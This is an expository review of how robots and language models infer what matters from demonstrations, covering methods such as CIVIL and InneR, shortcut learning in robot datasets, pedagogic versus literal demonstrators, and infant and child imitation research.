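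The method also needs inputs that represent causes and accompaniments separately. Performance on the car-in-a-valley task fell when the experimenters scrambled the inputs so that each number mixed position, speed and previous action.

Changing how a demonstration starts is often easier than scoring attempts or questioning an expert. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use such changes to decide which observations to hide from the learner. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their algorithm never hides an observation that influenced the expert. It may keep some observations that had no influence, but varying the start reduces the number. They applied it to two simple simulated systems, a pole on a cart and a reaching arm.

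A program can also change the scene in a model instead of in the world. In *Using Causal Analysis to Learn Specifications from Task Demonstrations*, Angelov, Hristov and Ramamoorthy (2019) had people guide a robot arm that carried a pepper shaker across a table. Careful demonstrators avoided all objects, normal ones avoided only cups, and aggressive ones took the shortest path. For each type, people showed both acceptable and unacceptable paths in 20 scenes. A network learned to distinguish the two, and the researchers then added objects to the scene and checked whether its classifications changed. If adding a cup rules out some paths for a type of demonstrator, the cup matters to that type.

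This saves the person's time, but it tests the network rather than the person. If cups always stood next to plates in the training scenes, the network may have learned to react to plates, and the test result would then be that plates matter.

### Letting people mark what matters

The person usually knows that the cup matters and the bowl doesn't. CIVIL, a method from Dai and colleagues, lets them point this out while they demonstrate, without waiting for the robot to ask about a named feature. They stick small cubes with printed patterns on the important objects so a camera can track their positions. They can also name objects aloud, as in "pick up the cup".

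Training has two phases:

1. Software blacks out everything in the camera images except the marked and mentioned objects. A network learns to summarise what is left, and part of its summary has to match the positions of the markers. A policy learns to predict the person's actions from the summary.
2. A second network learns to produce the same summary from the complete images. The robot uses this network afterwards, so it no longer needs markers or speech.

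Software also paints the markers out of the training images. Otherwise the markers would become accompaniments themselves, and the robot might fail once somebody took them off the cup.

In a simulated task, the robot had to pick up a red block. The block was on the left or right of the table in every demonstration. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded when the block was in the middle, while five other methods succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time. The other methods succeeded more than half the time when the block was in regions where it had appeared in the demonstrations.

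Dai and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on demonstrations that contained misleading patterns. In one task, a yellow cup always stood behind the button that the robot had to press, and in another, a bowl always stood in front of the cup that it had to pick up. These patterns no longer held in the tests. CIVIL did better than the two alternatives in all four tasks. One alternative received the outlines of the relevant objects and still succeeded less than 15 per cent of the time, partly because its object detection failed while the robot was moving. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of knowing which objects matter.

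Marking takes time that a person could spend on more demonstrations. In a study with 10 participants, each had five minutes to teach the robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. They gave about 11 demonstrations without markers and speech, and about 9 with them. The researchers pooled the participants' data and trained each method on seven minutes of it. CIVIL succeeded in more than 77 per cent of 27 trials, while ordinary behaviour cloning succeeded in about 40 per cent. Because the data were pooled, the result does not show how much individual teachers differ. Eight of the ten participants had also interacted with robots before.

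A person watching the brim of the cup may forget to mark the laptop. The first phase then removes the laptop from every image, and the second trains the robot to ignore it. After that, the robot cannot learn that the laptop matters, whereas it still could under the penalty that Hwang and colleagues put on unmarked features.

### Ignoring the same changes at similar moments

*Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (Christie, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents InneR, a method that requires nothing extra from the demonstrator. InneR adds to the training an assumption that if moving an object has no effect on the policy's action at one moment, it should have no effect at similar moments either.

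For example, an invented policy sets only the gripper's sideways position, based on the positions of a coffee machine and a banana. At one moment, the gripper shifts by 1 cm for every centimetre that the machine moves and by 0.3 cm for every centimetre that the banana moves. At another moment, the figures are 1 and −0.3. A flexible network that has seen few demonstrations can easily learn erratic responses like the one to the banana.

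InneR writes the responses at each moment as a row J and computes the matrix A = JᵀJ. In this example, the two matrices and their average are:

| | Machine × machine | Machine × banana | Banana × banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| First moment | 1 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Second moment | 1 | −0.3 | 0.09 |
| Average | 1 | 0 | 0.09 |

The eigenvalues of the average matrix measure how strongly the policy responds, across both moments, to changes in independent directions. Here they are 1 for the machine and 0.09 for the banana. A policy that sets a single number can respond to only one direction of change at each moment, so the second eigenvalue would be zero if that direction were the same at both moments. With n measurements and m action numbers, the n − m smallest eigenvalues are surplus. InneR's penalty is their share of the sum of all the eigenvalues, which here is 0.09/1.09, or 8 per cent.

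Training minimises both this penalty and the error in matching the demonstrations. The response to the banana shrinks, while the response to the machine can stay at 1. Older methods penalise the size of all responses, so they also make the policy less responsive when the machine moves.

What matters can change during a task, as it did in the reach from cup to coaster. The program therefore groups each moment with the seven others whose responses are closest to its own in direction, and averages only within that group. For policies that choose actions partly at random, the Fisher information matrix replaces A because it measures how action probabilities respond to changes in the scene.

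Christie and colleagues taught a real robot arm to close a coffee maker, stack two cubes and push a pot. They recorded 25 to 50 demonstrations of each task and added rotated and mirrored copies. In half the conditions, the policy also received the positions of an apple, an orange and a banana. Each method had 20 trials per task and condition, and the average success rates were:

| Irrelevant objects | Behaviour cloning | With InneR |
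|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 75.0% |
| Three | 18.3% | 56.7% |

The near-tie without irrelevant objects suggests that InneR helps by reducing their influence, not by improving the policy in general. However, InneR's policies moved the gripper only 15 to 19 per cent less than behaviour cloning's when an irrelevant object shifted, and about as much when a relevant one did. Small errors may add up over a whole movement, which could explain why success rose so much more.

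InneR penalises inconsistent responses, so it does not penalise a shortcut that is consistent. If the gripper moved by 0.3 cm with the banana at both moments, the eigenvalues would be 1.09 and 0, and the penalty would be zero. A policy that always goes 20 cm to the left of the bowl also incurs no penalty because its response is consistent, so InneR cannot distinguish between the two rules for the cup and the bowl.

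In one simulation, the irrelevant numbers had a correlation of 0.9 with the goal during training and none during testing. InneR roughly halved the final distance from the goal, from 7.0 to 3.2 for one kind of network and from 5.2 to 2.7 for another, but the policies still missed by a good deal. The method takes about five times as long to train, and Christie and colleagues have tested it only with object positions, not camera images.

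### When more varied data help

Large collections of robot recordings don't necessarily solve the problem, despite their variety. Open X-Embodiment, the best-known open collection, has over a million recordings, but Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* that it consists of many smaller datasets, each with its own rooms, camera positions and tasks. In a simulation, they asked three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, and all three picked up a Coke can instead. The spoon task and the can came from different datasets, and Xing and colleagues attribute the mistake to visual cues that had accompanied the can.

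Their explanation uses mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Take two datasets of equal size that share no camera positions and no tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the camera position reveals

4/(C + 4)

about the task, where C adds up the variety of camera positions and tasks within each dataset, measured in bits. With one camera position and one task per dataset, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the camera position gives the task away completely. With four equally common camera positions and four tasks in each, C is 8 and the result falls to one third.

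The fall is less reassuring than it looks because, in both cases, the camera position still identifies with certainty which dataset a recording came from, which provides exactly 1 bit. Variety only makes that bit a smaller share of the total information. The datasets must overlap in camera position to weaken the link between position and dataset.

Xing and colleagues tested this on a real robot with π₀, a policy pretrained on a large amount of robot data. They trained it further on two objects, each filmed from its own camera position. When they asked for the second object from the first camera position, the robot tended to handle the first object, and it succeeded in only 20 per cent of such swapped cases. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, raised success in the swapped cases to 75 per cent, although these demonstrations showed neither of the original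 objects from a new angle. If all four combinations of object and camera position are equally common, the third object reduces the information that the camera position carries about the task from 1 bit to 0.5. Artificial images of each scene from the other camera position raised success to 55 per cent.

Added variety can also reduce success. In another experiment, the researchers increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave every task its own position. Success in unfamiliar combinations fell to zero, because the camera position now identified the exact task. A teacher who rearranges the table between demonstrations should therefore move the laptop and the kettle independently of each other.

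### Objects moved out of the way

Sometimes the accompaniment is a deliberate action that was only a means to the goal. *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a person moves a box of crackers into a storage area and then puts a bowl on the stove. Storing the box may have been part of the goal, or the box may just have blocked the bowl's path. A robot that copies both actions might put the box away even when it isn't in the way. How often the person moves the box doesn't settle which explanation is right, because they would also move it in every demonstration if it always blocked the bowl.

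Huang and colleagues compare the two explanations by how efficient they make the person's movement look. For each possible goal, the support is

exp(−(cost of the observed path + cheapest cost from its end to the goal − cheapest cost from its start to the goal)).

Suppose moving the box 10 cm takes 1 unit of effort. The person moved it 40 cm, the shortest distance into the storage area, although 10 cm would have cleared the bowl's path. The support for storage is exp(−(4 + 0 − 4)) = 1, and the support for clearing the path is exp(−(4 + 0 − 1)) ≈ 0.05. The learner's odds are therefore about 20 to 1 in favour of storage, because clearing the path didn't require moving the box that far. If the storage area began after 10 cm and the path was clear only after 40 cm, the odds would be reversed.

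When the box's final position satisfies both goals, the cost of the observed path cancels out of the comparison, and the formula favours whichever goal was harder to reach. It therefore gives the same result for a person who carries the box 90 cm to the very back of the storage area as for one who stops as soon as the bowl can pass, although the extra distance is surely evidence that the first person wanted the box there.

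The researchers filmed 96 demonstrations in a mock kitchen, in which people cooked soup or tinned meat and an object blocked one of the steps. Their method recovered the exact goal in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 26 per cent for the best earlier method and 29 per cent for their own method without the explanation that an object was in the way. In a real kitchen, a robot that had learned from one of the videos left a box of sugar alone because the box wasn't blocking anything there. An accuracy of 47 per cent is still weak for a task with so few objects. The method also assumes that the demonstrator is trying to make the goal clear.

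### Examples that fit two rules

The same ambiguity arises when a user gives a language model worked examples instead of instructions. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 short labeled texts. In one set, the texts labeled 1 were all positive film reviews and the texts labeled 0 were all negative restaurant reviews, so the label could stand for the opinion or the subject. The researchers then had the models label 1,200 texts for which the two rules gave different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews.

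Since the examples fit both rules equally well, the answers showed which rule the models tended to follow. The tests, run in January 2023, used two versions of GPT-3. Both versions generally labelled reviews by opinion rather than by features such as subject, length or punctuation. On tasks with pairs of sentences, the original version tended to use shallow cues, such as whether the same words appeared in both, while the version trained to follow instructions used the meaning. Neither version showed a clear preference on comments that might be offensive.

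Si and colleagues also tried to steer the instruction-trained version towards the less obvious rule. Averaged over all the tasks, its answers followed that rule as often as this:

| What the user added | Answers that followed the less obvious rule |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.5% |
| Examples for which the two rules disagree | 51.6% |
| An instruction that states the rule | 54.7% |
| Label words that hint at the rule | 54.9% |
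| An explanation with every example | 64.3% |

Even when the user stated the rule, the model followed it only slightly more than half the time. Far more capable models have since replaced both versions of GPT-3, so these percentages are a poor guide to how well a current model follows such an instruction. But even a better model cannot tell which rule the user meant from the 16 original examples, because they do not show it. It can only guess the rule people usually mean, and that guess will be wrong for a user who wanted to sort the reviews by subject.

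## How a wish to teach changes the evidence

The 16 film and restaurant reviews fitted two rules. Someone who wanted to teach one of them could have ruled out the other by adding a positive restaurant review. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar example with numbers. If someone draws three even numbers at random, 2, 2, 2 is as likely as 2, 18, 202. But a teacher would choose 2, 18, 202, because 2, 2, 2 suggests that the rule is "the number 2".

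Most methods described so far assume that the demonstrator is only doing the task. But a person who guides a robot's arm usually knows that the robot is learning, and may change the movement to help it learn.

### Doing a task and showing it

Ho and colleagues build their model of teaching in three steps. The first is a doer, who picks actions by their value, so that better actions are more likely. The second is an observer who assumes that they are watching a doer and applies Bayes' rule:

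P_observing(goal | path) ∝ P_doing(path | goal) × P(goal).

The third is a teacher, who picks a path by how strongly it would make this observer believe in the right goal:

P_showing(path | goal) ∝ P_observing(goal | path)^α.

The number α measures how hard the teacher tries to be convincing. When α is zero, the teacher picks a path at random, and as α grows, the teacher becomes more likely to pick the most convincing one.

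A small invented grid shows the difference. A person carries coffee from the start to the desk, moving one square at a time.

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| free | free | free |
| start | printer | desk |

The straight route takes 2 steps and passes the printer. A detour through the top row avoids the printer and takes 4 steps. The observer considers two goals equally likely: the person only wants to reach the desk, or they also want to stop at the printer on the way. Each step costs 1 unit, and missing the printer costs another 3 if it is part of the goal. If these are the only two routes, the maximum entropy formula gives:

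| Route | Probability if the doer only wants the desk | Probability if the doer also wants the printer | Observer's belief in "only the desk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.881 | 0.993 | 0.47 |
| Detour | 0.119 | 0.007 | 0.95 |

A doer who only wants the desk usually goes straight past the printer, which leaves the observer undecided. A teacher with the same goal may walk twice as far to rule out the printer. The teacher takes this detour with probability 0.95/(0.95 + 0.47) = 0.67 if α is 1, and 0.97 if α is 5.

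This formula ignores what the detour costs the teacher. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use a later version in which the teacher maximises

reward from the task + κ × increase in the observer's belief in the right goal.

The detour takes 2 more steps than the straight route and raises the belief by 0.48 more, so it is worthwhile if κ is above 2/0.48, or about 4.2.

Teaching can change a demonstrator's route without making it longer. Ho and colleagues prove that, in a grid with two possible goals and routes of equal length, a teacher prefers the route that someone heading for the other goal would be less likely to take.

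### What people did when they had a pupil

To test the model, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online and had them navigate a grid with three possible goals. Doers earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, while teachers earned one if a partner who saw their path but didn't know the goal then did well. For two of the goals, the model predicts that teachers will favour a route that signals the goal more clearly. Teachers took that route in an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for doers, even though the partner would see them enter the goal on either route. Teachers also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the model did not predict.

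A second experiment, also with 60 people, was closer to teaching a robot which features matter. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. Doers took efficient routes to the goal. Teachers visited a greater variety of safe colours and stayed on them when they could have used plain white tiles. They also returned to squares they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for doers. Such loops don't help anyone reach the goal, but an observer can infer from them that the tiles are harmless.

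Participants lost no points for moving over safe tiles, and the two groups won about the same amount. The experiment therefore shows that people will take extra steps to teach, but not how much task performance they would give up to do so.

Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which treats every demonstrator as a doer. The algorithm recovered the tiles' values better from the teachers' paths than from the doers', so a learner can benefit from teaching even if it does not model the demonstrator as a teacher.

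### Spread that somebody chose

A teacher may vary their demonstrations deliberately, as in the tile experiment, whereas the variation in unobserved skilled movement is uncorrected noise. Someone who does the task efficiently and takes the same route every time gives an observer no evidence about the tiles beside it.

Deliberate variation is stronger evidence of indifference than uncorrected noise. If a teacher carries the cup past the laptop at 12 cm and then deliberately passes it at 48 cm, they are probably telling the learner that the distance doesn't matter. But this inference holds only if the teacher was thinking about the laptop.

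A teacher may also exaggerate. Suppose people who want a clearance of 20 cm pass the laptop at an average distance of 20 cm, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. A robot must decide whether the teacher wants 20 cm or 10 cm. Passing at 20 cm favours the right answer, 20 cm, by only 1.6 to 1, while passing at 40 cm favours it by 12 to 1. The teacher therefore has a reason to pass at 40 cm every time. A robot that takes the mean of the demonstrations as the target will learn to keep 40 cm away, and the small spread will make it treat this distance as a strict requirement.

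If the teacher worried that the learner might think the preferred distance is 30 cm, they would exaggerate in the other direction and pass closer than they like. To undo the exaggeration, the learner has to know which mistake the teacher was trying to prevent.

### What infants copy

Young children also have to work out which parts of a demonstration are intentional. In *Fourteen- through 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*, Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998) had 20 infants watch an adult perform two actions on an object, after which something interesting happened. The adult said "There!" after intentional actions and "Woops!" after accidental ones. The infants copied almost twice as many intentional actions as accidental ones. They may have understood which actions were accidents, or only learned that "Woops!" tends to follow actions not worth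 repeating. In either case, such words would be a useful cue for a robot, and movement data leave them out.

Somewhat older children often keep the goal but change the means. In 2000, Harold Bekkering, Andreas Wohlschläger and Merideth Gattis reported that when preschool children copied an adult who reached across the body to touch an ear, they tended to touch the correct ear but with the nearer hand. In the part of the study that inspired the robot experiment with coloured dots, children used the correct hand more often when there were no dots on the table and the movement was the only thing to copy.

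*Beyond rational imitation* describes the best-known experiment of this kind, a 2002 study by Gergely, Bekkering and Király. They showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. A week later, 9 of 13 infants copied the head touch if her hands had been free, but only 3 of 14 did if she had been using them to hold a blanket around herself. The original explanation was that the infants judged whether her action was rational. Occupied hands explained why she used her head, but an adult with free hands must have had some other reason.

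This resembles the case of the man with broken arms who pushes a lever with his foot. A robot could use the same reasoning to discard actions that the setting forced on the demonstrator. Whether infants reason this way is much less certain.

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the strange sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket had distracted the infants. They tested 58 infants and replicated the original result: 10 of 14 copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free, and 4 of 14 when they were occupied. In a third group, the adult wore the blanket throughout a five-minute warm-up so the infants could get used to it. Her hands were still occupied, but 11 of 15 infants copied the head touch. If they had been judging whether her action was rational, they should have copied it less. In a fourth group, her hands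 were free but two red smileys on the table served as a distraction, and 8 of 15 copied her, which is too close to the other results to be strong evidence by itself.

Another proposal, by Markus Paulus and others, is that infants copy what fits their own way of moving. Infants put their hands on the table when they lean forward, and the adult did this only when her hands were free. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) dispute the evidence for this proposal in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*. The proposal also doesn't explain why infants copied an adult in a familiar blanket.

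Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, did not reproduce the difference. They tested 30 infants in a laboratory and 33 at home or in day care. Half of the laboratory group and 42 per cent of the other group copied the head touch, and it made no significant difference whether the adult's hands were visible or covered. However, the adult never pretended to be cold, so the infants had less reason to think that she needed to hold the blanket.

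Király and colleagues have given up their original explanation because no result could have refuted it. It counted copying as rational in one condition and not copying as rational in the other. It also struggles to explain why the infants copied the head touch when they evidently knew the easier method, since they used their hands on the lamp as well. They now propose that infants treat an action as worth learning when somebody addresses them and then performs it. In a new experiment, 14-month-olds copied the head touch when the adult had communicated with them, but not when they merely saw her do it.

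This fits the idea that a wish to teach changes the evidence, but eye contact and speech may also work more simply, by alerting infants to when they should pay attention, as the review *The development of social learning* points out. Flatebø, Óturai and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for adult smartphone use affecting attribution of communicative intention*, tested whether toddlers aged 17 to 19 months make a subtler inference. In the first experiment, 48 toddlers watched an adult interrupt a demonstration either to use a phone or to fidget. Using a phone suggests that the adult has stopped communicating, but the researchers found no evidence that it affected what the toddlers copied.

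### The same actions from a novice and from a teacher

Preschool children provide clearer evidence, because experimenters can tell them what the demonstrator knows. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011), in *Children's imitation of causal action sequences*, showed children a toy that sometimes played music after a sequence of three actions, such as knocking, stretching and rolling. The children saw five sequences and then tried to make the toy play. In the first experiment, 81 children with an average age of four and a half watched an adult who said she didn't know how the toy worked. They saw one of three patterns:

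- **Fixed sequence:** music followed only one particular sequence of three actions.
- **Fixed ending:** music followed whenever the last two actions were a particular pair, whatever came first.
- **Any sequence:** the actions were the same as for the fixed ending, but music always followed, so the last action might have been enough.

In the second experiment, another 27 children saw the fixed ending, but the adult said that she knew the toy and would show them how it worked. This is what the children did:

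| Pattern and demonstrator | All three actions | Last two only | Last one only | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence, novice | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Fixed ending, novice | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Any sequence, novice | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Fixed ending, teacher | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

The first three rows show children using variation across demonstrations much as a robot might. When the first action changed and the music still played, some children left that action out, although they had never seen anyone perform the last two actions alone. The last row shows that what children infer from the same variation can depend on who is demonstrating. Seven children dropped the first action after watching a novice, but none did after watching a teacher.

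Buchsbaum and colleagues explain this by adding a term for how the demonstrator chooses actions:

P(cause | actions, result) ∝ P(result | cause, actions) × P(actions | cause) × P(cause).

A novice tries things out, so the middle term is the same for every sequence and drops out of the comparison. A teacher chooses actions that would lead the learner to the right cause. If two actions were enough, a teacher could have shown just those two, so always showing three suggests that the toy needs three. The variation in the first action may then mean that any action will work there, rather than that the first action can be skipped.

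The children may also have heard "I'm going to show you how it works" as a request to copy, and nearly half of those who watched the teacher did something else altogether. More recently, Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues tested 39 children aged three to five and 21 capuchin monkeys on a task with two actions and a reward (*Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information*). Only the children combined what they could see of the mechanism with what they knew about the demonstrator.

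### Copying steps that plainly do nothing

Children sometimes copy an action even when they can see that it is useless, which psychologists call overimitation. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) had a person use a tool to get a reward out of a puzzle box, with some actions that helped and some that didn't. Young chimpanzees copied both kinds when the box was opaque, but tended to leave out the useless actions when it was transparent and they could see which ones had no effect. Children aged three and four copied the useless actions in both cases.

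Children may copy useless actions because they mistake them for causes. Király and colleagues cite evidence that this explanation is incomplete, since preschoolers also copied actions they had already found to be unnecessary, apparently because they took them for norms. Buchsbaum and colleagues suggest that a teacher's demonstration makes the extra steps seem necessary, as it did with the musical toy.

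Teaching cannot fully explain why people copy useless actions. *Social Learning in the Real-World* observed children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment and had no contact with the person they watched. Of the 100 who saw a demonstration, 84 copied at least some of the useless actions, while only 18 of the 121 who had not seen one performed them. Adults copied about as often as children.

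The tendency to copy useless actions also varies between cultures. Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, tested Aka hunter-gatherers and their Ngandu farming neighbours in the Central African Republic, and found that Aka children copied fewer useless actions than Aka adults. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* suggests that more than one process is involved. Children at first copied friendly and unfriendly models equally, and preferred the friendly model's method only once they knew the task had several solutions.

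In most tasks, a learner can't see what each step does as easily as with a transparent box, so overimitation looks less foolish. Ho and colleagues give the example of someone who, while teaching a beginner to cook chicken, conspicuously washes their hands after touching the raw meat. A learner that kept only the steps with a visible effect on the dish would drop the handwashing. If the cook had instead wiped their hands on a towel out of habit, copying that would waste a little time. How much a robot should copy therefore depends on whether the person was teaching and how much harm wrongly omitting a step might do.

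### Mistaking a doer for a teacher

A robot that treats a demonstration as teaching can draw stronger conclusions from it, but they are wrong if the person was only doing the task. Milli and Dragan compare a literal learner, which assumes the person is only doing the task, with a pedagogic learner, which assumes the person is trying to teach a literal learner.

When a person walks straight past the printer to the desk, the literal learner puts the probability that the printer was part of the goal at 53 per cent. The pedagogic learner, assuming an α of 5, is 97 per cent sure that it was, because a teacher who didn't care about the printer would have walked around it. But a doer who wants only the desk takes this route 88 per cent of the time, so the pedagogic learner would usually be wrong about such a doer. Mistaking a teacher for a doer does less harm. If a teacher takes the detour, the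 literal learner is still 95 per cent sure of the right answer, although it could have been almost certain.

Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds for any task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff. Writing U for the payoff,

U(teacher, pedagogic) ≥ U(teacher, literal) ≥ U(doer, literal) ≥ U(doer, pedagogic).

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic learner is by definition the best response to a teacher. The second holds because a teacher does at least as well as a doer with a literal learner, since otherwise there would be no point in teaching. The third holds because the literal learner is the best response to a doer. A robot is therefore better off mistaking a teacher for a doer than the reverse.

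They then tested both learners on the paths that people had taken in the tile experiment. As expected, the pedagogic learner did significantly worse with doers than the literal learner did with teachers. But it also did slightly worse than the literal learner when people were trying to teach. This difference was not statistically significant, but the pedagogic learner should have had a clear advantage, and its model of teachers had been fitted to people's behaviour in this experiment.

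Part of the reason is that some people told to teach do not do it. The doer model fit 90 per cent of the doers better than the teacher model, but the teacher model was the better fit for only 70 per cent of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 30 per cent of supposed teachers acted as doers, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal learner's hardly changed. The pedagogic learner would still have been more accurate than the literal learner, so real teachers must also differ from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

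Giving the pedagogic learner a more realistic model, in which people mix teaching with doing, did not help. Milli and Dragan point out that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring goals. Their proof uses nine invented demonstrations, three from people with one goal and six from people with another. A model with the right frequencies of behaviour gives the true goals a joint probability of 0.125, while a model with the wrong frequencies gives them 0.148. (The paper prints an extra factor of ⅔ in the second figure, which would reverse the result.) But the example works only because the learner assumes that both goals are equally common, and the second model's error compensates for that false assumption.

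That cannot explain the failure with the tiles, where all the objectives were equally common. A more likely problem is that most of a path gives little evidence about the objective. A model may make better predictions because it captures how often people loop or hesitate, and still be wrong about the few moves that distinguish a safe colour from a dangerous one.

The proof supporting literal learners also assumes that the person's teaching helps the literal learner they actually have. Passing the laptop at 40 cm helps a learner that is deciding between clearances of 10 and 20 cm, but it harms one that copies the average distance. People who teach a robot as they would teach another person may not know which kind of learner it is. Milli and Dragan suggest that researchers might do better to make robots easier to teach than to build ones that rely on a detailed theory of teachers.
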